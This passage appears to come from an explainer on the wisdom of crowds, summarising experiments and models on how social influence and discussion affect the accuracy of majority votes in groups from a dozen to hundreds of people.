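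The laboratory experiment had eight sessions, with about a dozen people in each influenced group. On the 25 questions that most independent participants got right, independent groups had a correct majority 179 times out of 200, and influenced groups 160 times. Individual votes, however, were more accurate with influence. The experiment confirms a central prediction of the models of dependence, that members can become more competent while their majority becomes less accurate.

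A second, online experiment included groups of 100. On easy questions, later voters corrected early mistakes. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, an early wrong majority on a difficult question still remained after 100 people had voted.

The effect reversed on questions that most people got wrong.

| Online groups | Individuals right | Majorities right |
|---|---|---|
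| 15, independent | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| 15, influenced | 40.7% | 37.1% |
| 100, independent | 38.3% | 9.0% |
| 100, influenced | 37.1% | 30.0% |

On hard questions, which individuals got right less than half the time, the large independent groups were almost always wrong, as Condorcet's theorem implies. Influence more than tripled the accuracy of their majorities without making individuals more competent. A few correct early votes could start a run of correct votes, whereas a hundred independent people almost never produce a correct majority by luck. Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments for questions that most people get right, so they included few hard ones. Groups of 15 did not benefit from influence in this way.

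Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, offer a model that reconciles these and other results. A person judges privately with weight 1 − w and follows the crowd with weight w. If a share x of the others favours the correct answer, the probability that this person chooses it is

(1 − w)I + w · x²/[x² + (1 − x)²],

where I is the probability of being right alone. The last fraction exaggerates majorities, so that a 60 per cent majority attracts 69 per cent of followers. For I = 0.55 and w = 0.4, a large group settles at about 62 per cent correct. For w = 0.8, it settles at either 90 or 13 per cent, depending on how it starts. Yang and Grenier reanalysed four earlier experiments and found signs of this split into two outcomes in some of them.

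The voting procedure affects which outcome is more likely. If everyone first votes alone and then revises under the others' influence, the starting majority reflects the whole group. Yang and Grenier report an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which this influence tended to help groups whose starting majority was right and to harm the others. If people vote in turn, the first few votes can determine the result, so a very large committee that publishes a running count would give its earliest voters much more influence than the rest.

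### Arguing in a crowded room

In the experiments with voting, people saw answers but not reasons. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) studied much larger groups whose members could argue. At science fairs in 11 French cities, 1,958 visitors formed 33 groups of about 20 to 210 people. Each visitor worked on a problem alone for five minutes, then discussed it with up to eight neighbours for about ten minutes.

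Thirteen groups each worked on one of two logical or mathematical problems. Before discussion, only two of the groups had a correct majority. After ten minutes of discussion, all 13 did. On the harder problem, the share of correct answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent. Without discussion, adding members who were so likely to be wrong would have made a wrong majority more likely.

Discussion works unusually well for problems whose solution can be proved, because anyone who finds it can show a neighbour that it is right. When groups averaged their estimates on factual questions, all six groups became more accurate on one question, but on the other question, two of the four groups improved and two got worse.

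The same groups answered before and after, so extra time may explain part of the gain. But Mercier and Claidière describe an earlier experiment that makes this less likely. In it, groups of 11 to 25 improved faster when neighbours could talk than when they could only see each other's answers. The two experiments support the distinction between exchanging evidence and copying opinions, at least when members can check the evidence for themselves.

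### Committees of hundreds or more

The studies test different parts of the theory at very different sizes.

| Prediction | Evidence | Largest groups | Measured correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence can make many votes worth few | Kaniovski and Leech | 9 | No, only agreement |
| Copying can raise competence but lower majority accuracy | Frey and van de Rijt | About 12 | Yes |
| A larger majority is more often wrong if competence is below one half | Frey and van de Rijt | 100 | Yes |
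| Exchanging reasons can make a wrong majority right | Mercier and Claidière | About 210 | Yes |
| New sources help more than new members of old groups | Navajas and colleagues | 1,400 in groups of 5 | Yes, but for averages |

None of these studies varies the size of a bloc or the influence of an opinion leader while recording how often a majority is right. The thresholds at which a bloc or a leader takes control of a very large committee are therefore mathematical results that these studies do not test. The studies also do not test the predicted loss of accuracy from counting votes in two stages, or show whether average competence falls as a real committee grows from dozens of members to hundreds.

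Experiments with a hundred people are poorly suited to finding the thresholds. In the opinion-leader model, raising the rate of copying from 15 to 20 per cent lowers the accuracy of a 101-member committee only slightly. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 300 decisions at each rate to detect the difference reliably. With 10,001 members the drop is much larger, and a few dozen decisions would be enough. A researcher could collect them by asking a very large online group unrelated questions with known answers and showing a new leader's answer for each.
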